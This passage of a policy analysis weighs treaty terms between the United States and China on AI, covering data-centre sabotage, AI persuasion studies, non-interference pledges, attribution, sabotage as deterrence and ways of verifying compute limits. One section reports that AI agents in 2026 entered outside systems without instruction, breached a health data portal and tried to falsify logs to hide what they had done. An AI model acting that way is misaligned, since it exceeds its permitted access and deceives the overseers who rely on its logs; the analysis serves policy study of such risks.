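The last sentence departs from the 1988 agreement, which protects every nuclear installation whether or not it is on the list. If protection depended on listing, each side would have a reason to declare its data centres. The list would reveal little that satellites couldn't, because sites of this size need a lot of power and cooling equipment.

The ban on installing anything is meant to prevent preparation for sabotage. It covers only power, cooling and control systems because a general ban on breaking in would also ban spying, and neither government would keep that promise. A cooling system contains much less worth stealing than a researcher's email, so a tool hidden in one has few likely purposes other than sabotage. American agencies made a similar argument about Volt Typhoon's choice of targets.

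Tampering with a training run would be much harder to detect than a power cut. Training runs often go wrong on their own, and nobody knows in advance exactly how good a model will be. If a rival's hackers corrupted some of the data and the model came out 5% worse than expected, its developers would probably look for a bug rather than suspect sabotage.

The clause would also protect military work. A party could run its weapons software in a listed data centre, or power a naval base from a listed substation, and the other party would have to leave both sites alone. The drafter could exclude sites with military users, but inspectors can't tell from the chips what they are used for. It may be better to accept that the clause will protect some military work, as India and Pakistan did with their enrichment plants.

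### What AI persuasion might achieve

The case for a clause on politics depends partly on how well AI can change people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four persuasion experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them. They did not know which. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

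| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | Extra shift achieved by AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers let the debaters choose the topics, paid for about eight hours of preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, the debaters spent another eight hours using a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

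The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

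When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on attitudes from the human persuaders, or any effect on donations from either the AI or the humans.

As a rough calculation, suppose a foreign government's chatbots spoke once with 5% of voters, and each point of attitude change became a point of vote share among them, which is generous. The overall result would move by about 0.6 points if the conversations took place just before the election, and by 0.1 points if they took place ten months earlier. That could decide a close election, but it wouldn't give one country control of another. Few people would spend 14 minutes in such a conversation outside a paid study. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations have a cumulative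 effect.

People are most likely to have repeated contact with an assistant they use every day. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies building these systems could influence debate by deciding which positions their models argue for. A follower that accepted access to the leader's models as a shared benefit would therefore be more exposed to this influence.

### Where influence becomes interference

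International law already forbids intervention in another state's affairs. UN talks on cyber security have recalled a 1965 General Assembly declaration on non-intervention, according to a document in the Cyber Policy Portal. The International Court of Justice explained the rule in 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States. It said that intervention is unlawful when it uses coercion over choices that a state is entitled to make freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. The court found that the United States had broken the rule by arming and training rebels. It did not count American economic pressure as a breach, although the United States had stopped aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90% and imposed a trade embargo.

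So the existing rule gives a follower little protection from a richer rival that threatens to cut off trade. The rule probably doesn't cover persuasion either, since a voter who changes her mind after talking to a chatbot hasn't been forced to do anything. Some lawyers argue that large-scale deception can amount to coercion, but states haven't agreed on this.

A drafter could forbid secrecy instead of coercion. The two tests give quite different results:

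| Act | If the test is coercion | If the test is secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| A state broadcaster publishes in the rival's language | Allowed | Allowed |
| A government openly threatens to cut off AI services unless the rival changes a law | Disputed | Allowed |
| A government secretly funds a political party | Disputed | Forbidden |
| State-run chatbots pose as local citizens | Disputed | Forbidden |
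| A company quietly makes its model favour one candidate | Probably allowed | Forbidden only if the term covers companies |
| Hackers change a vote count | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Even the first row would cause disputes. VOA, which the US government funds, first published its report on the US-China channel for AI incidents in Mandarin. Americans would call that journalism, but the Chinese government has long treated such broadcasts as hostile propaganda.

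### The pledge of 1933

Roosevelt and Litvinov exchanged promises of non-interference on the day the United States recognised the Soviet Union (*Communications between the President Franklin D. Roosevelt and Maxim Litvinov*, 1933). Litvinov, the Soviet foreign minister, promised that his government would refrain from any act "liable in any way whatsoever to injure the tranquillity, prosperity, order, or security" of the United States. Read literally, that promise was so broad that selling cheap grain could have broken it. In a more specific paragraph, he promised that the Soviet Union would not allow any organisation on its territory that aimed to overthrow the American political or social order.

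Roosevelt made the same promises, but only within the limits of the Constitution and American law. He couldn't lawfully have silenced Americans who wanted the Soviet government to fall.

The Communist International, or Comintern, directed communist parties around the world from Moscow. By August 1934 the US State Department had listed five breaches of the pledge, all of them speech, meetings or plans. They included a Comintern meeting in Moscow only weeks after the exchange of letters, American communists' attendance at that meeting, and a radio message urging an American communist newspaper to lead the workers' struggle.

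In July 1935 the American ambassador, William Bullitt, warned Litvinov about the Comintern's upcoming world congress. Litvinov replied, "What? Is there to be one?" Bullitt reported that Litvinov claimed, with a broad grin, that Stalin knew no more about it than he did. The congress met in Moscow for nearly four weeks, and American communists spoke there about their part in strikes.

When Bullitt delivered a formal protest on 25 August, a Soviet official who had not yet read it told him that the Soviet government would reject it, according to Bullitt (1935). Two days later the Soviet government replied that it had never taken on obligations "of any kind with regard to the Communist International". *Die Proteste der Vereinigten Staaten und anderer Mächte bei der Sowjetregierung* (1935), a German legal article, reproduces the exchange. Cordell Hull, the US secretary of state, answered in the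 press that the pledge "irrefutably" covered the Comintern. The Press Association's *Protest to Moscow* reported that the Soviet ambassador in Washington complained in turn about anti-Soviet propaganda in America.

Hull had the better reading of the text, but nobody could rule on the dispute. The United States had already granted recognition, so its only remaining leverage was to break off diplomatic relations, which it didn't want to do over speeches. Britain had a similar promise and got the same denial, according to Hansard (1936).

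A modern clause could be much narrower:

> Neither party shall secretly run, fund or direct AI systems that discuss the other party's politics with people in that other party's territory. Any such system that a party runs openly shall display the name of that party's government throughout. Neither party shall alter the other's voter rolls, ballots or vote counts.

This doesn't restrict broadcasting, diplomacy or trade, so it avoids most of the quarrels of 1935. But an openly American chatbot might still change many minds in China, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Beijing could block it. Washington would find it harder to block a Chinese one, because American courts protect the right to receive foreign political material. The clause also doesn't cover a company that makes its own model favour one side,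 unless a government told it to.

### The pledge on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of ...", including trade secrets, with the aim of giving its companies a competitive advantage (Conventus Law, 2015). The promise covered only this kind of theft and still permitted ordinary spying for security purposes, which suited both governments. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*, officials would meet twice a year to review how quickly each side had answered requests for help with malicious cyber activity.

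The best-known measurements come from FireEye, an American security company that tracked 72 hacking groups it linked to China. CFR's *US-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* reports that the number of networks these groups were actively breaking into fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

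But FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. It suggests several causes. Xi was centralising control of the armed forces and cracking down on officials who used state resources for private ends. Researchers had publicly exposed Chinese hacking units. In May 2014 the United States had indicted five Chinese officers for commercial espionage, and in 2015 it threatened sanctions. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* notes that some Obama officials saw the decline as proof that their approach had worked.

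The figures may also exaggerate the change. FireEye could count only the break-ins it noticed, and CFR points out that the hackers may have become stealthier. Stealth alone probably doesn't explain the drop, since FireEye's chance of noticing a break-in would have had to fall about sixfold in three years. A better objection is that the count covers all kinds of break-in, while the pledge covered only theft for commercial advantage. Lawfare notes that between late 2015 and 2016 the groups still got into American chip companies and other high-tech firms. FireEye could detect these break-ins but couldn't tell how the hackers would use the files.

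In 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said that China was breaking the agreement. By then the two countries were in a trade war. The agreement may have helped for a time, but the threat of indictments and sanctions was always present, so it is weak evidence that a promise would work without such threats.

A similar promise about AI would have a large gap. A government that stole a rival's model weights could say it wanted them for defence, even though the same weights would be just as useful to its companies. A promise meant to protect weights would have to forbid stealing them for any purpose.

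### Who did it, and on whose orders

The main difficulty with all of these promises is attribution, which means establishing who is responsible for an act. Investigators have to find the computers the intruder used, then the people who controlled them, and then whoever gave those people their orders. The UN experts warned in their 2015 report that tracing an operation to a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state. Hackers often work through other people's machines, and anyone can copy their tools.

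Suppose that a listed data centre fails and investigators find software that the rival is known to use. Before they found it, they thought there was a 40% chance that the rival was responsible. The rival's operations leave such traces 90% of the time. If other hackers imitate them 30% of the time, the chance that the rival did it becomes:

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 67%

That is too uncertain to justify retaliation. If only 5% of other hackers could leave the same traces, the chance would be 92%. The most useful evidence is therefore the hardest to fake, such as an intercepted order, but publishing it would reveal how the government got it.

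Hackers sometimes make an attack look like another country's work. In February 2018, hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with software that contained clues pointing to North Korea. Security researchers found that the clues had been planted, and in October 2020 the United States charged Russian military officers with the attack. That delay of more than two years would be far too long for a party that has to respond before its rival's lead becomes decisive.

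In the Comintern dispute, everyone knew who had held the congress, and the argument was about whether the Soviet state was responsible for it. International law sets a high standard for holding a state responsible for groups it supports. In the Nicaragua case, the court held that the United States was not responsible for everything the rebels did, although it had paid and armed them, because it had not been shown to control the particular operations. A treaty can set a lower standard, for instance by making each party responsible for anyone it funds and for companies under its jurisdiction.

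### When nobody gave the order

In 2026, AI agents broke into outside computers without any person telling them to. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking many steps on its own, such as running programs and visiting websites. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models entered the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to falsify logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

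Existing norms don't cover such cases well. The UN experts asked states not to "knowingly" let others use their territory for wrongful acts, but the US government can't knowingly allow an attack that the company running the agents hasn't noticed. OpenAI realised only on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, that its agents had probably carried it out. If the target had been a Chinese power company, Beijing might have spent that week planning its response to an American attack.

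The parties could deal with this through a duty of control and a duty of notice:

> Each party shall require its companies to keep their AI systems out of computers they have no permission to use, and to report any such entry within 24 hours of discovering it. If the computers are in the other party's territory, the first party shall notify the other within a further 24 hours and hand over the relevant logs. It shall make the company stop the system and pay for the damage, whether or not anyone ordered the entry.

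Under the last sentence, investigators don't have to prove an order or show what anyone in government knew, but they still have to establish which company ran the system. Responsibility should fall on whoever runs a model, not whoever trained it, because anyone can download an open model. The logs have to be stored where agents can't edit them.

The analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that unauthorised access by an AI agent would probably trigger notice, and that both governments would first need laws requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious harm, such as an AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. The clause uses the lower threshold of unauthorised access, because a harmless intrusion into a hospital's network may be followed by a harmful one. This threshold would produce more reports, many of them trivial, and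 companies would dislike revealing their failures to a rival government.

A government could also disguise a deliberate attack as an accident. It would still have to pay and hand over logs, but it might accept that in order to disable a rival's best data centre. A further rule could treat a third entry by the same company's systems within a year as a breach by the state. This would be harsh on a government whose companies were merely careless, but it would give that government a good reason to regulate them.

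### Sabotage as a deterrent

A promise not to sabotage data centres conflicts with a well-known proposal for keeping the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, and that expecting this should deter every state from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

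In their view, this is already the default, and states need only recognise it. A data centre above ground can't be defended against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get at it. The sabotage would rise through several levels, most of which the draft clause forbids:

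| Level | Example | Under the clause on data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages | Allowed |
| Covert sabotage | Making a training run fail quietly | Forbidden |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling cooling or a nearby power plant | Forbidden |
| Physical attack | Firing missiles at a data centre | Forbidden, and also breaks the attack ban |
| Wider hostilities | Threatening targets unrelated to AI | Covered by the attack ban |

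Giving up sabotage could be a serious concession for a follower. If the leader were about to build a system that would give it a decisive strategic advantage, sabotage might be the follower's last means of stopping it. A clause that only protected data centres would therefore help the leader most. The follower should ask for something in return, such as a limit on compute or a right to inspect. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections.

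The threat of sabotage may be less useful than its proponents suggest. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that deterrence based on this threat is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that AI may make projects much better at resisting hackers. If so, deterrence would depend entirely on missiles, and a state would have to risk war to stop a rival's training run.

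MAIM also offers states little protection against a rival that outgrows them. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave ordinary commercial AI services alone, but in Davidson's account a leader could come to dominate through those services. There might never be a particular project or moment that seemed to justify sabotage.

### An exception for enforcement

The drafter could try to keep both the protection and the threat. An exception for projects that a party considers "destabilising" would be useless, because the party that wanted to carry out the sabotage would also decide whether it was allowed. The exception needs facts that both sides can check:

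> A party may disable a data centre of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents if the site is missing from the other party's list, or if it has been closed to inspectors for 14 days. It must first identify the site to the other party and give that party 7 days to open it to inspectors or shut it down. It may not endanger anyone's life or cut off power to other users.

This would be fairly easy to apply, but the warning would undermine covert sabotage, which depends on surprise. With a week's notice, the owner would disconnect the site from outside networks, change the passwords and search for intruders. The other party might then have only missiles left, which the exception forbids because they would endanger lives. International law also forbids them except in self-defence, because a state may not respond to another's breach of a treaty with force.

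Without the warning, the exception would permit sudden sabotage based on one side's intelligence. A mistake could start the conflict the agreement was meant to prevent, and the victim might not know whether the attack was lawful enforcement or the start of a war. Each side would also want to plant tools in advance at any site that might later lose its protection. The main clause forbids planting them at listed sites.

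Hendrycks and colleagues mention a better possibility, a joint off-switch. The parties could build one into every listed site, so that neither would need to break in. The party in breach could refuse to use it if both parties had to consent. If either could use it alone, that party could shut down the other's banks and hospitals in an unrelated dispute.

To discourage misuse, each use of the switch could stop the same share of both countries' listed compute for 72 hours. If the leader has 5 units and the follower has 1, stopping 2 of the leader's units would also stop 0.4 of the follower's. Each side could tolerate this in an emergency but would have a reason not to use the switch casually. The switch would not affect sites missing from the list. Those would still require the exception, with all its problems, unless the parties had agreed in advance to destroy compute after a breach.

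## Checking whether the terms are kept

A joint off-switch affects only the chips that a party has declared. Compute ceilings, capability tests and joint laboratories have the same limitation, so all of these measures depend on four steps. A party declares its chips and their locations, inspectors confirm the declaration, someone monitors what the declared chips do, and someone searches for undeclared chips.

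Two reports describe most of the available methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, covers how governments could locate AI chips, rule out a forbidden training run on known chips, and make sure that a model under test is the real one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides the work in much the same way and describes six largely independent layers of verification, but it covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months.

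Both reports focus on chips, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out.

### Declaring the chips and counting them

A useful declaration would give the serial number and location of every chip. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because only a few companies make advanced chips and developers are getting better at training one model across several smaller sites. Inspectors would establish where each chip is at the start and then make sure it stays there.

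Physical inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors visit a site, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. They can check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1% of the chips on a site's list are missing, looking for 300 randomly chosen serial numbers gives a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

A chip could also prove roughly where it is. Servers at known locations send it a message and time the reply. Light covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 4 milliseconds can't be more than 600 km away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Scher and Thiergart therefore think chips would need better protection against tampering first.

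Sales records provide another check. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. Comparing the two numbers shows a gap of about 50,000 chips, but it doesn't show where they went or whether anyone broke the law.

### Watching what the chips do

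Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. The table lists the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe, together with bandwidth limits, which Scher and Thiergart consider promising.

| Method | What it observes | How ready it is | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs of the code and models that each chip ran | Some exist, but a determined state could probably defeat them | Whether the chip's maker built in a secret weakness |
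| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Prototypes | Work that stays inside one group of chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | How hard the chips are working | Sensors exist, but the analysis needs research | What the work is for |
| Bandwidth limits | How much data moves between groups of chips | Small tests | Whether a developer will use the output to train another model |
| Whistleblower programmes | What insiders know | Usable now | Anything that loyal insiders keep quiet about |
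| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Usable now | Lies that people tell well |
| National intelligence | Messages, purchases and building work | Already in use | Proof that a government can publish without exposing its methods |

Several of these methods support what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A data centre records what its chips do, and inspectors check whether enough unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors can account for 98% of them, the other 2% could still provide about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% of full speed, enough for 25 training runs at the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft, but only a fortieth of a run at Forethought's ceiling of 10²⁷. A low ceiling therefore requires far more accurate accounting than a high one.

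To check the records, inspectors can rerun a random sample of the declared work on a separate cluster and compare the results. If a party has disguised a forbidden training run as 3,000 ordinary jobs, inspectors who rerun one job in 1,000 have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the disguised jobs. But the same model often gives slightly different outputs when it runs twice on the same input. Developers can make the outputs exactly repeatable, though this reduces speed by about 5%, according to the American company Thinking Machines. Both parties also have to trust that the separate cluster won't leak what it processes.

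### Hardware tests in 2026

Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips can block most large training runs without affecting ordinary services. In these runs, many copies of a model constantly exchange information about how to adjust it, but copies that answer customers' questions do not need to communicate with one another.

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested this on two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes a second during training. It peaked at about 0.7 megabytes a second during image generation, the most demanding of the ordinary services they tried. A limit of 1 megabyte a second would separate training from these services, but loading a model onto the chips also briefly exceeds that limit and would need an exception.

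They also tried a training method designed to reduce communication, which cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. They report that the limit still worked, but that is a hundredfold reduction, and better methods could weaken the limit further. The test was also very small, and the monitoring software ran on the operator's own servers. To catch a state that wanted to cheat, inspectors would need equipment that the operator couldn't alter.

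Larger tests are under way. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and a testbed of H100 chips at Lucid, another company in the field, where a government-funded team will try to defeat the equipment. Amodo has also tested wiping a rack's memory at intervals so that the results of forbidden training can't build up. An early attempt seems to have taken about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped.

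People disagree about how soon verification could be ready. Astral Codex Ten reports that the equipment for Plan A would take one to two years. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years with a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart expect most methods to need years of research. Friedman points out that Plan A's own assessment lists important work, including physical inspection and large-scale monitoring, as not started or not on track.

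A complete verification system that could withstand a hostile state will therefore probably take longer than a year or two, though inspectors could start counting chips much sooner. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the United States build hardware testbeds and a fully verifiable data centre now. Building them would settle some of the disagreement.

Until then, much of the checking would depend on people reporting violations. Suppose a secret project employs 500 staff, and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 92%. With 50 staff, it is 22%. A government would choose loyal people and watch them closely, so the real chances could be much lower. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up but are unsure how effective they would be.

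### How many chips could stay undeclared

Plan A relies on the hidden share of compute being small. The AI Futures Project estimates that about 99% of AI compute is in large, declarable data centres. A slightly different figure in Astral Codex Ten, that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, also comes from the project. The project reasons that the biggest sites are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as entire power plants produce, and that the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC would lead to the rest.

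As an independent comparison, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI thinks investigators and journalists could detect anywhere from 10% to 80% of it.

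The Chinese government could find many of the smuggled chips and declare them. If it chose not to, American sales records would be a poor guide to where they were. A small share of the world's chips can also be a large share of one country's. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents and a Chinese stock of about 2 million. If 1% of the world's chips were undeclared and all of them were in China, they would make up 11% of China's stock.

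The smuggled share could fall as countries build more chips. The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* projected a world stock of 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027, and the chips smuggled by 2025 would be less than 1% of that. But Epoch AI estimates that smuggling roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025. If the number of smuggled chips grew in proportion to the world stock, it would reach about 3 million by the end of 2027. The 99% figure is plausible for the world if both governments first stop the smuggling, but it is probably too high for China today.

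Plan A's cost estimate is also hard to check. 80,000 Hours reports that the initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion and would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. For a $40 billion data centre, that would be $40 million to $400 million.

Independent estimates cover only parts of the system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) estimates that a demonstration device for recording a cluster's traffic would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus relatively cheap parts. Naci Cankaya, who works on network taps, has estimated that physically isolating a cluster for rerunning work would cost less than 1% of the data centre's total cost. Given these figures, Plan A's range looks reasonable for equipment. But losing 5% of a data centre's speed to make its work repeatable could easily cost more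 than the equipment.

### A secret project beside the open ones

Suppose two countries each have 10 million H100-equivalents, and one of them hides 1.5% of its stock, or 150,000 chips. The declared data centres in both countries spend 20% of their compute on research and share the results, so they work almost like a single project with 4 million chips. The secret project has no customers and uses all its chips for research.

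The secret project then has about 3.8% as much research compute as the open projects, although it has less than 1% of all the chips. If the open projects spent 64% of their compute on research, the secret project would have only 1.2% as much research compute. So an agreement that slows open research also makes any secret project larger relative to the open ones.

Algorithms can change the comparison even more. Suppose the open projects' algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as MIRI's draft assumes. Through leaks and its own discoveries, the secret project might match all of that improvement, half of it or a tenth. Half means that its algorithms improve 1.7-fold a year, and a tenth means 1.1-fold. After three years, its effective research compute would be the following share of the open projects':

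| Chips hidden | It matches all the improvement | Half | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 (1.5% of the country's stock) | 3.8% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 500,000 (5%) | 13% | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| 1,000,000 (10%) | 26% | 5.1% | 1.4% |

A secret project with 150,000 chips and full access to the open projects' methods would be stronger than one with a million chips and very little access, so publishing research could strengthen a secret project. To reduce this risk, the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would rely more on extra compute than on new algorithms, because a secret project can't copy chips.

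In the Plan A scenario, a hidden Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029. The world has 200 million and uses roughly half of them for research, so the project has about a 200th of the world's research compute. Astral Codex Ten reports that the project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Some readers asked why it would take so long, since open companies in the scenario are only about a year from fully automating AI research when the deal is made.

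The answer depends on how the speed of AI research scales with compute, which nobody knows. If speed were proportional to compute, the secret project would need 200 years to do what the open projects could do in one. If speed rose with the square root of compute, the project would need 14 years, close to Plan A's answer, and with the cube root it would need about six.

In the example with two stocks of 10 million chips, using the square root, a secret project would need about five years with 150,000 chips and about two with a million. This assumes that the project makes all the progress itself, so access to published algorithms would shorten these times. A decade is possible, but a government shouldn't count on having that long.

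How much the hidden chips matter also depends on the term. Hiding 1.5% of a national stock barely changes the ratio between two countries' compute. But 150,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed could reach MIRI's training ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than five hours, and 10²⁷ FLOP in about six months. A ceiling on training runs therefore requires a much more thorough search for hidden chips than a ceiling on national stocks.

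### When inspection is itself a threat

A more thorough search would also reveal more about the country under inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors must see enough to be confident that a state is complying, but what they see may also help their government attack that state. If one side needs more access than the other can safely allow, they can't reach an agreement, even if both would be better off with fewer weapons.

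Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991, in great-power rivalry before the Second World War, and in the Cold War. The danger to Iraq was real. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was, which might have encouraged an attack.

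Both worries apply to AI. An inspector who read a company's training code to confirm that a run was legal could also learn methods that would save a rival months of work, which would mostly hurt the leader. A full list of chips might show that the follower was even further behind than its rival had thought. And if the two countries might sabotage or bomb each other's data centres, the locations of those centres would be as useful to an attacker as to an inspector.

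Engineers have proposed ways to show less. In the system described in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, inspectors can check a data centre's work without reading it:

1. Network taps record the data that enters and leaves a group of chips.
2. The operator keeps the recording and gives the inspectors only a hash, a short code calculated from it. The hash doesn't reveal the data, but even a small change to the recording would produce a different hash.
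3. Later, the inspectors choose some recordings at random. The operator puts them into an isolated computer, which checks them against the hashes and reruns the work.
4. The isolated computer tells the inspectors only whether the work matched the declaration and followed the rules.

The operator can't rewrite a recording after learning that the inspectors have chosen it, because the hash would no longer match. Both sides also need to be sure that the choice is random. So that neither can steer the result, each side can pick a secret number and give the other its hash, and then both reveal their numbers and combine them to choose the sample.

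The isolated computer is the obvious weakness. A Chinese operator might fear that an American machine would leak its secrets, and American inspectors might fear that a Chinese machine would give false results. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that the two sides can repeat the calculations and compare results, so that they both need to trust only simple parts that can be inspected. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* uses passive optical splitters, which copy the light in a fibre without any processor. Such taps could leak secrets too, so Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, suggests keeping them very simple and letting the operator monitor everything they send out.

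A zero-knowledge proof could go further by showing mathematically that a computation followed certain rules, while revealing nothing else about it. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, call such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI. Proving only a random sample of computations would help. If a proof took a million times as much compute as the computation it covered, a data centre could still prove one computation in a billion by setting aside 0.1% of its compute. But a party could then falsify about three billion computations before its chance of being caught reached 95%.

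At declared data centres, these methods weaken Coe and Vaynman's argument, because inspectors may learn little beyond whether the operator followed the rules. The methods help much less with the search for undeclared chips, because inspectors may have to enter a building that the host says contains none. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses a similar problem by letting a member demand an inspection of a suspicious site, where the host may cover up sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. However, no member made such a demand in the treaty's first 25 years.

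The objection is even stronger for weapons. Harack and colleagues expect severe political resistance to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as the military. An inspector who examined a drone's software closely enough to confirm how it chose targets would also learn how to defeat the drone. Friedman notes that even for data centres, each government would have to trust the other not to use inspections to gather intelligence. Privacy-preserving equipment reduces what a dishonest inspector can learn, but the inspector still sees the building, its power supply and its guards.

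### What each side would see

The table applies these methods to the terms that limit or share an advantage. It assumes that inspectors and equipment are already in place, and the times are rough judgements. Benefit sharing is the easiest to check in one respect, because the recipient notices at once if nothing arrives. But the recipient may not know whether it received everything it should have.

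| Term | Visible evidence | Who sees it | How soon | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National ceiling on chips, or a ratio between two stocks | Serial numbers, sales records and the chips themselves | The other party's inspectors | Days at a declared site, possibly years at a hidden one | Chips that never entered the records |
| Limit on growth in compute | Chip factories' output and new building work | Inspectors at factories, and satellites | Months | Small hidden purchases, and better software |
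| Ceiling on training runs | Traffic between chips, and reruns of sampled work | Inspectors using sealed equipment | Hours to weeks | Runs on undeclared chips |
| Cap on the share of compute for research | Records of what the chips did | Independent auditors | About three months | Research that a company labels as customer use |
| Cap on the capability gap | Test scores of declared models | A joint testing body | Three months or more, with an error of several months | Secret models and deliberately low scores |
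| Duty to publish research | Code, methods and experimental results | Anyone | On publication | A method that a company withholds |
| Payments from AI profits | Bank transfers and company accounts | The recipient and auditors | The next day if a payment is missing, a year or more if it is too small | Profits that companies book elsewhere |
| Access to models or rented compute | Whether the service works | The recipient | Immediately | A better model that the leader keeps for itself |
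| Joint laboratory | The laboratory's training runs, methods and models | Both parties' researchers | As the work happens | A parallel project, and talented researchers whom a party keeps at home |

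## How long the limits hold and how a breach is answered

Discovering a breach helps only if the other party still has time to act. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) for two countries that both stop making their AI more capable. Gan finds that such a pause becomes harder to keep the longer it lasts, even if nobody cheats, because both countries go on installing chips. A country that cheats in the second year can use more compute than one that cheats in the first, so it needs less time to get ahead.

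### How a follower catches a halted leader

The follower in Gan's model improves its AI through its own research and through diffusion from the leader. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, so the follower learns a lot when it is far behind and very little when it is almost level. If the leader halts and the follower's own research continues at a constant speed, the follower catches up after this many months:

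T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

Here G is the gap when the leader halts, a is the follower's monthly progress from its own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

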